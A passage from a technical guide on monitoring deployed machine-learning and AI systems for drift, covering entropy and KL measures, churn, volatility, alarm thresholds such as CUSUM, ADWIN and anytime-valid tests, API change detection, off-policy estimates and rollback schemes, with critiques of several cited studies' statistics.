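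Verma also found that low entropy accompanied useful learning in some later runs. In a run without the token-level restriction, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. In the fifth version, accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750 as entropy declined. These gains may be partly noise. Verma calculates that a score on a 36-question test is uncertain by about 16 points either way, and the best scores at step 750 were 7 to 11 points lower on a 500-question test.

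To judge a fall in entropy, an operator needs accuracy on unseen cases and a separate entropy figure for each kind of request. Training has worked if the support assistant becomes nearly certain of the correct response to questions that have only one. If it also becomes nearly certain where several responses are acceptable, it has lost variety that might have helped it find better ones.

### Entropy as a warning of forgetting

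Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, propose entropy as an early warning of catastrophic forgetting. They start from an identity:

KL(*n* ‖ *b*) = −Σ *n*(*a*) ln *b*(*a*) − H(*n*).

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, which requires the baseline's probabilities, and the second is the new policy's entropy. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model 32 times, with different learning rates and different mixtures of new and general data. Entropy changed by 0.0559 on average and cross-entropy by 0.0363. The researchers conclude that entropy accounts for most of the variation in KL divergence and can be used as a proxy for it.

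That conclusion is too strong, because the divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, and the two can move together. In the support assistant's original shift, entropy fell by 0.206 and cross-entropy by 0.167, leaving a divergence of only 0.039. In the swap, entropy did not change, so the entire divergence of 1.72 came from the rise in cross-entropy. Wu and colleagues themselves say that matching entropy does not guarantee matching behaviour.

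To test the warning directly, they recorded how far each run's entropy on a set of general instructions had moved from its original value by step 20, and the model's score at step 150 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was −0.617, so runs with a larger early movement tended to score lower later, and this movement accounts for about 38% of the variation in the final scores. With 32 runs, the *p*-value for this correlation would be about 0.0002, but the reported value is 0.014, which would fit about 15 runs. Either the figure is wrong or the calculation left many runs out.

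Even if the correlation is correct, the learning rate may explain it. A high learning rate changes a model faster in every respect, so it could cause both the early movement in entropy and the later loss of knowledge. The operator already knows the learning rate, and the study does not establish how much measuring entropy improves predictions based on it. The study also does not compare entropy with KL divergence at the same step, so it is unclear how much warning an operator loses by using entropy, which takes less compute. The general instructions were also in the training data, so they were not a held-out anchor set.

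Wu and colleagues then used the signal to control training. Their method, ECHO, mixes general data into training and raises its weight when entropy rises or falls from its original value. The weight starts at 0.5 and grows by five times the deviation, so a deviation of 0.1 doubles it. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, measures the new skill.

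| Training method | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.22 | 9.78 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.89 | 58.83 |
| ECHO | 51.53 | 59.34 |
| KL penalty | 54.47 | 55.29 |

ECHO prevented less of the loss in general knowledge than the KL penalty, which prevented most of it, but ECHO learned the new skill better and does not need a copy of the baseline in memory. Compared with a fixed mixture of data, ECHO raised the MMLU score from 61.61 to 74.55 on one 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 69.47 to 70.00 on a 9-billion-parameter model. The results come from single training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

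During ordinary fine-tuning, entropy on general data rose as the model forgot. In Verma's first run, entropy fell as learning stalled. A monitor that checked only for falling entropy would have missed the forgetting.

### Policy churn

Many deployed systems take the most probable action. For these systems, a useful measure is policy churn, the share of situations in which the preferred action changes after one update. If 12 of 1,000 stored requests have a new preferred action after an update, churn is 1.2%. The table compares churn with entropy and KL divergence for three changes on a single request.

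| Change in probabilities | Entropy | KL(*b* ‖ *n*) | Preferred action changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 to 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.746 to 0.540 | 0.056 | No |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 to 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | 0.746 to 0.746 | 1.72 | Yes |
| 0.51, 0.49 to 0.49, 0.51 | 0.693 to 0.693 | 0.0008 | Yes |

The reversal in the last row counts fully toward churn, although it barely raises KL divergence. But the fall in refusals from 5% to 1% in the first row doesn't add to churn, because answering was the preferred action before and after.

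Churn compares successive versions, so it does not measure distance from the baseline. Suppose each of 20 updates changes the preferred action on 1% of the stored requests. The final version differs from the baseline on 20% of requests if every update affects different ones, but it may not differ at all if the updates keep reversing the same ones. The operator can distinguish these cases by also comparing each version's preferred actions with the baseline's. Repeated reversals are a fault even when the distance stays small, because a customer who asks the same question on two days may get different treatment.

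### Volatility

Churn measures volatility in a system's choices. An operator can also measure volatility in its results, such as accuracy or the share of requests it resolves. There is no standard formula, but a simple one is the mean absolute change between periods:

*V* = Σ |*m*(*t*) − *m*(*t* − 1)| / (*T* − 1),

where *m*(*t*) is the figure in period *t*, *T* is the number of periods, and the sum runs from the second period to the last. Downside volatility adds only the changes for the worse and divides by the same *T* − 1.

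Suppose the support assistant resolves 90%, 92%, 88%, 91% and 91% of requests in five successive weeks. The changes are 2, 4, 3 and 0 points, so its volatility is 2.25 points. The only fall is 4 points, so its downside volatility is 1 point. Another assistant resolves 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 82%. Its overall volatility is lower, at 2 points, but its downside volatility is also 2 points, twice the first assistant's. An operator who minimised overall volatility would therefore choose the second assistant, even though its resolution rate falls every week.

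The standard deviation would rank the two assistants in the opposite order, at 1.5 points for the first and 3.2 for the second. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for monitoring models that revise their own work, uses it to measure volatility. The standard deviation ignores the order of the periods, so a steady decline scores the same as those values shuffled.

Sampling noise also adds to the measured volatility. If an assistant's true rate stays at 90% and the operator checks 400 requests a week, the measured rate still changes by an average of about 1.7 points from week to week. The first assistant's 2.25 points could then be mostly noise.

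*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) used both versions of volatility to compare ways of maintaining a model that predicts loan defaults. The data covered 1.35 million American-style consumer loan records, with loans issued before 2010 used for initial training and nine yearly test periods from 2010 to 2018.

Volatility here is the sum of the yearly changes in AUC and calibration error. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. Calibration error is the gap between predicted and actual default rates.

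They compared four policies. The first never updated the model. The second recalibrated it every year, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but keeps the ranking of borrowers. The third retrained it every year on the previous three years of loans. The fourth, a selective policy, acted only when the loan data had shifted enough, and retrained only after a severe shift. Each retraining cost 5 units and each recalibration cost 1.

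| Policy | Mean AUC | Overall volatility | Downside volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.0321 | 0.0195 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.0422 | 0.0240 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.0309 | 0.0138 | 45 |
| Selective updates | 0.641 | 0.0286 | 0.0166 | 12 |

The selective policy had the lowest overall volatility, but yearly retraining had lower downside volatility and ranked borrowers better. Yearly recalibration was more volatile than leaving the model alone. Rahman and Tabassum suggest this happened because each recalibration overreacted to noise in a single year's data.

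The evidence for the ranking of the policies is weak. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 pairs of thresholds for the selective policy on the same nine years and chose the pair with the lowest volatility within a cost limit. A similar setting with one fewer recalibration had a volatility of 0.0349, worse than the 0.0321 for no updates. The 95% intervals for selective updates (0.026 to 0.069) and yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066) also overlap almost entirely. The figure for no updates lies outside its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078, probably because the resampling method shuffles the years and volatility depends on their order.

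The paper also seems carelessly prepared. At the stated prices, the selective policy's one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7 units, not the reported 12, unless the 12 includes the initial training. The text also contains leftover marks from a drafting tool. Someone would need to repeat the comparison on other data, with thresholds fixed in advance, before an operator could rely on it.

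### Composite indices

An operator who tracks several measures may want to combine them into one number. The Goal Drift Index of Sahoo and colleagues compares a model's revised answer with its first one. It is a weighted sum of four scores:

- change in meaning, from the angle between numerical representations of the two texts (weight 0.38);
- change in the distribution of recent answers (0.29);
- change in structure, such as length and layout (0.21);
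- change in vocabulary (0.12).

Revision stops if the index exceeds 0.44. The meaning score is at most 1 and adds at most 0.38 to the index, so a change in meaning cannot stop revision by itself. If the representations of the two answers are at right angles, as they would be for unrelated texts, the score is 0.5 and adds 0.19.

Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and threshold using 18 tasks with three rounds of revision each, and people labelled which answers had drifted. They then tested the scheme on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and factual questions. The average index stayed below the threshold in all three areas, at 0.320, 0.330 and 0.354. But an operator who looked only at the average would have missed the 170 violations, including 91 fabrications, that separate rule checks found on the factual questions.

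The test also cannot show that the index prevented drift, because it included no run without monitoring. The paper gives the share of tasks that reached a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The lower figure is probably the mistake, since 173 of 189 is 91.5%.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a viability index for AI agents. It combines three margins, each of which is the unused fraction of an allowance. A margin is 1 when the agent has used none of the allowance, 0 at the limit, and negative beyond it, with a floor of −1. The index is

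0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin.

The drift margin uses the KL divergence of the agent's actions and tool calls from their reference, and the fairness margin uses differences in how the agent treats groups of people.

Suppose an agent has full margins for drift and stability but treats one group so differently that it reaches twice the fairness limit. Its index is still 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.40. When the other margins are full, no single failure can make the index negative, because no component has a weight above 0.5. A complete failure on drift, which has a weight of 0.5, would bring the index to zero.

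Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the index can stay positive after one limit has failed, so their system also classifies the agent by its worst margin. But they still use the index to predict when the agent will leave its safe range, by fitting a straight line to the last 50 values and extending it to zero. If the fairness margin is 0.30 and falls by 0.03 at each evaluation while the other margins stay full, the agent will reach the fairness limit after 10 evaluations. The index is 0.79 and falls by only 0.009 each time, so the forecast is 88 evaluations. Marín and Chaudhary call such late estimates conservative, but they are optimistic, and an operator who relied on them could act too late.

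The index does not capture some failures. In one of the paper's worked examples, an agent makes a series of transfers that each look normal but together amount to fraud. The index stays in its safe range throughout, and a separate check on sequences of actions blocks the last transfer. The paper supports the scheme with such examples and published catalogues of agent failures, and leaves quantitative testing to later work.

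A safer design gives each component its own limit and raises an alarm when any component crosses its limit, so the operator also knows which one to investigate. It keeps the weighted sum for plotting trends. But each additional limit adds another chance of a false alarm, so the limits have to account for the number of components.

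## How are alarm thresholds set?

An alarm threshold is the value of a monitored figure at which the operator acts. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, which are alarms raised when nothing has changed, but it shortens the detection delay, the time or number of observations between a change and the alarm.

Suppose the support assistant's operator sends the stored refund request 100 times a day and counts the answers. The baseline answers 70% of the time and the changed policy 80%. The table compares three thresholds.

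| Alarm if answers reach | False alarm on a given day | Average time between false alarms | Change caught on a given day | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 11% | 9 days | 87% | 1.2 days |
| 80 | 1.7% | 61 days | 56% | 1.8 days |
| 85 | 0.04% | about 7 years | 13% | 7.8 days |

The choice of threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed drift would each do. An alarm every nine days may be tolerable if someone can check it in ten minutes, but probably not if each alarm takes the assistant out of service.

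### Why repeated checks mislead

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of giving a false alarm each time it is run. Over twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and over ninety it is 99%.

If the operator plans exactly twenty checks, testing each at a 0.25% false-alarm rate keeps the overall chance of a false alarm just under 5%. The operator can divide the 5% in the same way among several measures tracked at once. But a deployed system has no planned last check, so the operator does not know how many checks to divide by.

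*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms when monitoring judge models, which are language models that grade another system's output. A judge can change when its provider updates the model or someone edits the scoring prompt. To detect such changes, Li had the judge regularly re-score items that people had already rated, 240 times in each stream of data. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated at every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in another.

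### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that adds up evidence across observations instead of testing each batch afresh. With *b* as the baseline and *n* as the changed policy the operator wants to detect, it works as follows:

1. Start the sum *S* at zero.
2. After each observed action *a*, add ln[*n*(*a*)/*b*(*a*)].
3. If *S* has fallen below zero, reset it to zero.
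4. Raise an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

For the support assistant's original shift, each answer adds 0.13 to the sum, each referral subtracts 0.27 and each refusal subtracts 1.61, so one refusal cancels about twelve answers. Under the baseline, the sum would fall by an average of KL(*b* ‖ *n*) = 0.056 per action, but the reset keeps it near zero. After the change, it rises by an average of KL(*n* ‖ *b*) = 0.039 per action.

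A threshold of ln(10,000), about 9.2, ensures an average of at least 10,000 observations before a false alarm. Dividing it by 0.039 gives a detection delay of roughly 240 observations. This approximation assumes that the operator knows the new distribution in advance. The threshold is also cautious, since for these probabilities a false alarm would take more than 200,000 observations on average. A threshold of about 6, which the operator could find by simulation, would give roughly one false alarm per 10,000 observations and a delay of about 140.

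Raising CUSUM's guaranteed average from 10,000 to 100,000 observations before a false alarm adds only ln(10)/0.039, or about 60 observations, to the detection delay. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If every probability had moved only half as far, the delay at the original threshold would be about 1,100 observations, even with CUSUM tuned to that smaller change.

Tuning for the wrong change can also delay the alarm or prevent it. Suppose the assistant starts referring cases to a human instead of refusing them, while the operator still runs CUSUM with the original figures. The sum then rises by only 0.011 per action, and the alarm takes about 830 observations instead of the 170 needed with correct tuning. If the assistant instead starts refusing 70% of the time, the sum falls and the alarm practically never comes. An operator who fears several kinds of change should run a CUSUM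 for each, with higher thresholds so that together they stay within the allowed false alarm rate.

The Page-Hinkley test is related to CUSUM and detects a change in an average without needing a formula for the new distribution. It subtracts the running mean and a small allowance from each observation and keeps a running sum of the results. It raises an alarm when this sum exceeds its lowest earlier value by a set threshold, and measuring from that lowest value has the same effect as CUSUM's reset. If an answer counts as 1 and anything else as 0, with an allowance of 0.05, the shift from 70% to 80% answers raises the sum by about 0.05 per observation. Reaching a threshold of 10 then takes at least 200 observations, and usually somewhat more because the running mean begins to follow the change. The false alarm rate at this threshold is unknown until the operator tests it on unchanged data.

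### ADWIN

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, compares recent observations with older ones, so the operator doesn't have to specify a baseline or a size of change. Observations must lie between 0 and 1. The method keeps a window of them and repeats these steps:

1. Add the newest observation to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, trying each possible split.
3. If the means of the two parts differ by more than √[ln(4*N*/*δ*)/(2*m*)], report a change and drop observations from the older end. *N* is the number of observations in the window, *δ* is the permitted error, and 1/*m* is the sum of 1/*N*(old) and 1/*N*(new).
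4. Continue until no split exceeds the limit.

ADWIN's window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. Suppose the assistant's share of answers rises from 0.70 to 0.80 after 10,000 observations, and *δ* is 0.05. ADWIN needs about 730 new observations to detect the change, compared with 240 for CUSUM, because its limit must hold for any distribution between 0 and 1. Common implementations use the variance of the data to tighten the limit, and skip some splits of the window to save time.

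ADWIN's reference moves with the data, so a change slow enough to stay under the limit gradually becomes part of the window. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that *δ* bounds the chance of a false alarm only within one window, and that the chance over the whole stream keeps rising as the number of implicit tests grows.

### Anytime-valid monitoring

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a stronger guarantee, under which a monitor is valid at level *α* if its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most *α*. CUSUM can't provide this guarantee because it will almost certainly raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

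One way to build such a monitor is to track the wealth from a series of bets that the system has changed, starting with a wealth of 1. Each observation multiplies the wealth by a factor that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every observation and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

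For the support assistant, the factors could be the probability ratios *n*(*a*)/*b*(*a*), which are 1.14 for an answer, 0.76 for a referral and 0.20 for a refusal. These ratios average exactly 1 under the baseline. If the policy has already changed when monitoring starts, the wealth reaches 20 after about 80 observations (ln(20)/0.039).

A late change is harder to detect because, after 1,000 observations of the unchanged baseline, the gambler has typically lost nearly everything and would need about 1,500 more observations to win it back. CUSUM's reset prevents such losses but also removes its lifetime guarantee. An anytime-valid monitor can limit the losses by basing its bets on past data and betting little while nothing seems to have changed.

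*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network to choose the bets. The baseline and the current model answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates both answers on a property such as toxicity. The network has learned from earlier prompts which scores tend to come from which model. If its outputs for the two scores are *φ* and *φ*′, the test multiplies the wealth by (1 + *φ* − *φ*′)/exp(*ε*). Without the tolerance *ε*, the test would eventually detect any difference in the scores, however trivial. Dividing by exp(*ε*) stops the wealth from growing, on average, unless the two score distributions differ by more than the operator has allowed.

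Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and ran the test with a tolerance of zero. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of trials of 2,000 samples each. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but with only 24 repetitions per model, this means at most one false alarm per model.

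Li's monitor also uses bets, and Li compares it with Page-Hinkley on the same data. Li set the Page-Hinkley threshold on 60 unchanged streams to allow false alarms on at most 10%. Page-Hinkley stayed within that limit, but when a slightly more lenient model replaced the judge, it raised an alarm in only 8% of runs on one data set and 40% on the other. The betting monitor needed no streams for calibration and raised an alarm in 97% and 83% of runs, respectively. Its false alarm rate was about 3% on unchanged streams of the first data set.

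Li also describes a scheme for telling whether an alarm about a product comes from the product or from its judge. The judge re-scores a fixed set of human-rated items, whose scores can change only if the judge does. If the alarm on these items comes first, or soon after the alarm about the product, the scheme attributes the change to the judge. This works only if the judge re-scores enough items. With 200 items and one re-scored after every fifth product output, the scheme attributed the change to the product in none of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. With 50 items and one re-scored after every twentieth output, it did so in 48 of 60 runs, and an operator who trusted those results would have rolled back a healthy system.

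The lifetime guarantee can come with a long delay. glide's software tutorial *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant whose hallucination rate starts at 28%, with an alarm limit of 30%. In 50 weeks without drift, separate weekly tests raised four false alarms and the anytime-valid monitor raised none. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15. The weekly tests raised their first alarm in week 10, before the rate had changed. The anytime-valid monitor raised its first alarm in week 38, about 20 weeks after the rate had passed the limit, when it was near 55%. The delay was long because this monitor averages all weeks since the start, so the low early rates offset the high recent ones. It also ran at a confidence level of only 70%, and a higher level would have delayed the alarm further.

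### Detecting falling rewards

The CUSUM calculations above treat observations as independent, but rewards in reinforcement learning usually aren't. For example, an agent keeping a pendulum upright earns low rewards for many steps in a row once the pendulum starts to fall. A monitor that counted each of those steps as separate evidence would be too quick to raise an alarm after a single fall.

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021; first released in 2020) describes a test for deteriorating rewards in trained agents that run in episodes, such as repeated attempts to balance a pendulum. In a simulated running task with 1,000 steps per episode, rewards were correlated over hundreds of steps and were much noisier in some parts of the episode than in others.

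A simple remedy is to add up each episode's rewards and compare the totals, since separate episodes are independent. But the monitor then has to wait for an episode to end, and the noisy steps can hide a fall in the quiet ones. Greenberg and Mannor instead record many episodes of normal operation and estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each step's reward varies and how it moves with the others. Their test weights the rewards *x* by the inverse of this matrix:

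*s* = **1**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *x*,

where **1** is a vector of ones. An unusually low *s* raises the alarm.

Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both fall by 1. Their total falls by 2 and has a standard deviation of about 10. The test gives the second reward a hundredth of the first one's weight, so the weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1. Relative to the noise, this fall is about five times as large as the fall in the unweighted total, so the test needs about one twenty-fifth as many episodes to detect it. When rewards are correlated, the inverse matrix also removes some of the noise they share.

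Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same false alarm rate is more likely to detect a drop in rewards than theirs, if the rewards are normally distributed and all drop by the same amount. For drops that affect only part of an episode, they use a variant that adds up only the lowest weighted values.

The monitor runs this test many times per episode, so the operator has to allow for repeated looks. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold with a bootstrap, a method that simulates new data by resampling old data:

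1. Draw whole recorded episodes at random and join them into an artificial history in which nothing changes. Keeping the episodes whole preserves the correlations inside them.
2. Run the test at every point where the live monitor would run it, and record the most extreme result.
3. Repeat this many times, and choose the threshold that only 5% of the artificial histories cross.

In the running task, the monitor tested 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, or 2,000 times in all, yet the measured false alarm rates were close to 5%. The 5% limit applies to each period of 50 episodes, so the chance of at least one false alarm over ten periods would be about 40%.

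Greenberg and Mannor ran the tests on three simulated tasks, with 100 runs for each kind of change. When they raised the penalty for using force, their own tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on average reward, a standard CUSUM and Hotelling's test (which checks several averages at once) detected very few of these changes. In the pendulum task, the test on average reward missed the change even when the penalty tripled. Greenberg and Mannor report that their tests were often orders of magnitude faster. The delays they report cover only runs that ended in an alarm, so detection rates are better evidence than delays where the other tests rarely raised one.

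The weighting can also produce misleading results. With a longer pendulum, the most heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while others fell, and the main test did badly. With a shorter pendulum, the tests raised alarms even though the average reward had gone up. Running the variant alongside two standard tests, with one bootstrap threshold for all three, gave reasonable results in every scenario.

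The method requires a fixed policy and many recorded episodes, about 300 in the running task. If the system keeps learning, a drop in performance could come from either the policy or the environment.

### Detecting changes behind an interface

A company that uses another firm's language model through an interface has no rewards to monitor and no access to the weights. Researchers have recently tried to detect unannounced changes to such models from their outputs alone. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of texts collected at different times with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

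*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that needs only one output token per request. It sends the letter "x" and records the log probabilities that some providers return for the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over many requests and compares the averages. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices.

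The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for over four months and collected more than 1.7 million responses. With a test after each response, even one false alarm per 10,000 tests would have produced about 170 false alarms. They therefore flagged a change only when the difference between successive 24-response windows was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. This left 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so it is unknown how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many real changes the high threshold missed.

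*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without log probabilities, which most endpoints don't return. It searches for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied. At the lowest sampling temperature, a model should always choose its most likely token, but its outputs on these prompts still vary. A tiny change in the model can make it choose the same token every time. The method samples each prompt 50 times for reference, then checks for changes by sampling five prompts three times each.

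With only three samples per prompt, an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two tokens will give the same one all three times in a quarter of checks. This happens on all five prompts at once only about one time in 1,000. A 23-day trial on 53 endpoints flagged a change only if the average total variation from the reference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. This rule reduces false alarms but adds a four-day delay. It flagged eight endpoints, and a provider's public changelog directly confirmed that one of them had switched to a different model.

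These methods are useful for deciding when to run a fuller test, but they are too sensitive to be a good trigger for rollback. A change in hardware can set them off, and so can a single step of fine-tuning that may have no practical effect.

### Thresholds without calibration

Many thresholds are round numbers or software defaults, and the same number can be too low in one setting and too high in another. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common detectors in simulated 30-day monitoring. One of them, the population stability index (PSI), adds the KL divergences in both directions between binned old and new data. It gave frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 samples.

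Because of sampling noise, a fixed alarm level for the population stability index (PSI) has a different false alarm rate for every batch size. With ten bins and a large reference set, noise alone gives an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of new samples. That is 0.18 for 50 samples, close to the common alarm level of 0.2, but only 0.009 for 1,000.

A threshold can also be set too high to have any effect. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) train robot policies on their own failures. They accept an update only if error on held-out data rises by at most 10% and the robot's first action differs from the original policy's by at most 0.05 on average per coordinate. Both limits are software defaults and, according to the paper, are not statistically calibrated.

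Cui and colleagues reviewed 113 archived validation entries. The largest drift was 0.0160, less than a third of the 0.05 limit, so all 13 rejections came from the limit on error. With the error limit unchanged, a drift limit of 0.02 or 0.10 would have led to the same decisions, while 0.01 would have changed four. Some entries are repeated records of the same training run, so there were fewer than 113 independent tests.

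Lowering the drift limit would not necessarily have helped. One rejected update, trained while a safety filter was correcting the robot's actions, had a drift of 0.0129 and did worse than an accepted one on a difficult task. Another, trained for longer than usual, had a drift of 0.0150 and completed the same task in 55.3% of attempts, compared with 36.0% for the standard update. Any drift limit that rejected the first would also have rejected the second. The limit on error would have rejected both.

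To calibrate an alarm threshold, an operator needs to compare the baseline with itself, at the live monitor's batch size and frequency, to see how large the measured drift can get when nothing has changed. The operator also needs to run the monitor on versions with known faults to see whether it detects them and how soon. If the drift values from the two tests overlap, as they may for small changes, the operator needs more observations per check or a different measure.

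## After an alarm, should the system retrain, wait or roll back?

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but not that the baseline would do better than the current policy. Since the baseline no longer handles live traffic, the operator has to estimate how it would have performed on recent traffic before deciding whether to restore it.

### Estimating how the baseline would have performed

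A shadow run of the baseline is enough when the correct answer is revealed regardless of what the system did. If a model predicts whether a flight will be late, the arrival time shows which version was right. The support assistant's case is harder because, when it answers a customer whom the baseline would have referred, nobody learns how the referral would have turned out. Agarwal and colleagues call this partial feedback.

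A canary release gives the baseline to a random share of customers, so the operator can compare outcomes despite partial feedback. But some customers then receive the worse version, and each additional version in the comparison needs its own share of traffic.

Inverse propensity scoring avoids both costs by reusing decisions that the current version has already made. Microsoft's Decision Service, the MSN news system, was an early deployed system built around it. For each decision, the service logged the situation *x*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the probability *p* with which it had chosen that action. The estimated average reward of another policy *π* over *N* logged decisions is

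ips(*π*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1{*π*(*x*) = *a*} *r* / *p*.

The term 1{...} equals 1 when *π* would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. Dividing by *p* makes up for the decisions in which the current version chose a different action from *π*.

Suppose the support assistant has handled the refund request 1,000 times with its current probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and reviewers have given each case a reward of 1 if it was handled well or 0 if it was handled badly. A policy that always refers matches 190 of these decisions, of which 171 went well. Dividing 171 by 0.19 gives an estimated 900 successes in 1,000 cases, or 90%. The baseline chooses at random, so its estimate multiplies each reward by *b*(*a*)/*p*, where *b*(*a*) is the baseline's probability of choosing the action taken and *p* is the assistant's.

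| Action | Times taken | Handled well | Weight for the baseline | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 800 | 480 | 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 | 420 |
| Refer | 190 | 171 | 0.25/0.19 = 1.32 | 225 |
| Refuse | 10 | 5 | 0.05/0.01 = 5 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 656 | | 670 |

The current version handled 65.6% of cases well, and the estimate for the baseline is 67.0%. The standard error of this 1.4-point difference is about 1.0 point, so the operator can't yet be confident that the baseline is better. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the ten refusals, because each successful refusal counts five times. About 2,100 logged decisions would bring the difference to two standard errors. A canary release that split customers evenly between the two versions would need about 18,000. It compares separate groups, while the log lets the operator compare both policies on the same customers.

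The more policies are compared, the more data inverse propensity scoring saves relative to split-traffic tests. According to Agarwal and colleagues, its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, and they cite a calculation in which comparing one billion policies takes as much data as 21 ordinary split-traffic tests.

The method works only if the current version still has some chance of taking each action the baseline would take. If the assistant had stopped refusing, the log would contain no refusals, the estimate would omit the 25 successes in the table's third row, and more data would not correct it. The Decision Service can meet this condition by choosing at random with a set probability and following its usual policy the rest of the time. If it chose at random among ten articles 20% of the time, each article would have a probability of at least 0.02, so no decision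 would count more than 50 times.

The log also has to record the system's own choice, even when people override it. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, which can override the system, and Agarwal and colleagues note that typical systems then record only the editors' choice. The Decision Service also waits the same fixed time after every decision before learning from it, to avoid favouring actions that bring quick rewards, such as clickbait.

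Even a correct estimate describes only the period in the log. If customers' needs change tomorrow, the baseline's advantage may disappear.

Agarwal and colleagues report that two deployments of the service raised clicks by 25–30% and a third raised revenue by 18%, though their introduction gives a range of 14–25%. Those gains came from learning new policies, so they are weak evidence of how well the estimates would guide rollbacks.

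The method is much weaker for agents that make many decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. As a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size is the number of logged runs divided by the average squared weight. With the probabilities above, the average squared weight is 1.19 for one decision, 5.8 for ten and about 1,100 for forty. The operator would therefore learn about as much from a thousand logged conversations of forty decisions each as from one conversation with the baseline. A small canary release is the better test for such an agent.

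### A scheme with separate triggers for each response

Sadeghian and colleagues tested Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR), a scheme for models that classify a stream of inputs. The correct answer, or label, eventually arrives for every input, whichever model handled it. In the main experiments, each label arrived 800 observations late.

RAR retrains only when three conditions, which the paper calls gates, hold together:

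1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of a training window of 2,700 observations, which begins at the estimated start of the drift.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points from its level before the drift.

Detectors react late, so observations just before an alarm may already reflect the change. RAR therefore measures the earlier accuracy on a window that ends 200 observations before the estimated start of the change. Without this gap, RAR would underestimate both the earlier accuracy and the loss in accuracy.

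If the detector raises an alarm but either of the other gates fails, RAR waits. It keeps the current model in service, alerts a person and monitors more closely. It also alerts a person when accuracy falls noticeably without a detector alarm. If the missing labels arrive while the detector's alarm is still active, RAR checks the gates again and may retrain.

A retrained model then enters the two-stage canary. It receives 20% of traffic until 300 of its inputs have labels, then all traffic until another 600 have labels, with the old model in a shadow run. To become the new reference, it must also pass a test based on the inputs that only one of the two models got right:

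*z* = (*w* − *l*) / √(*w* + *l*) ≥ 1,

where *w* counts the inputs that only the new model got right and *l* those that only the old model got right. With 40 wins and 30 losses, *z* is 1.2 and the new model stays. With 36 wins and 30 losses, *z* is 0.74 and the old model returns.

This test is lenient, since a new model that is no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time. It also misses small improvements. With 600 labels, the smallest true gain it has an 80% chance of detecting is between 1.7 and 3.4 points, depending on how often the models differ. Detecting a one-point gain as reliably would take about 1,700 to 6,800 labels.

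Three findings during the canary trigger a rollback:

- The new model's accuracy is below the old model's by more than a set margin.
- The inputs are corrupted for a sustained period. For example, a feature's average moves more than three standard deviations from normal, too many values are missing, or a feature sticks at one value.
- The new model does worse than always guessing the most common label.

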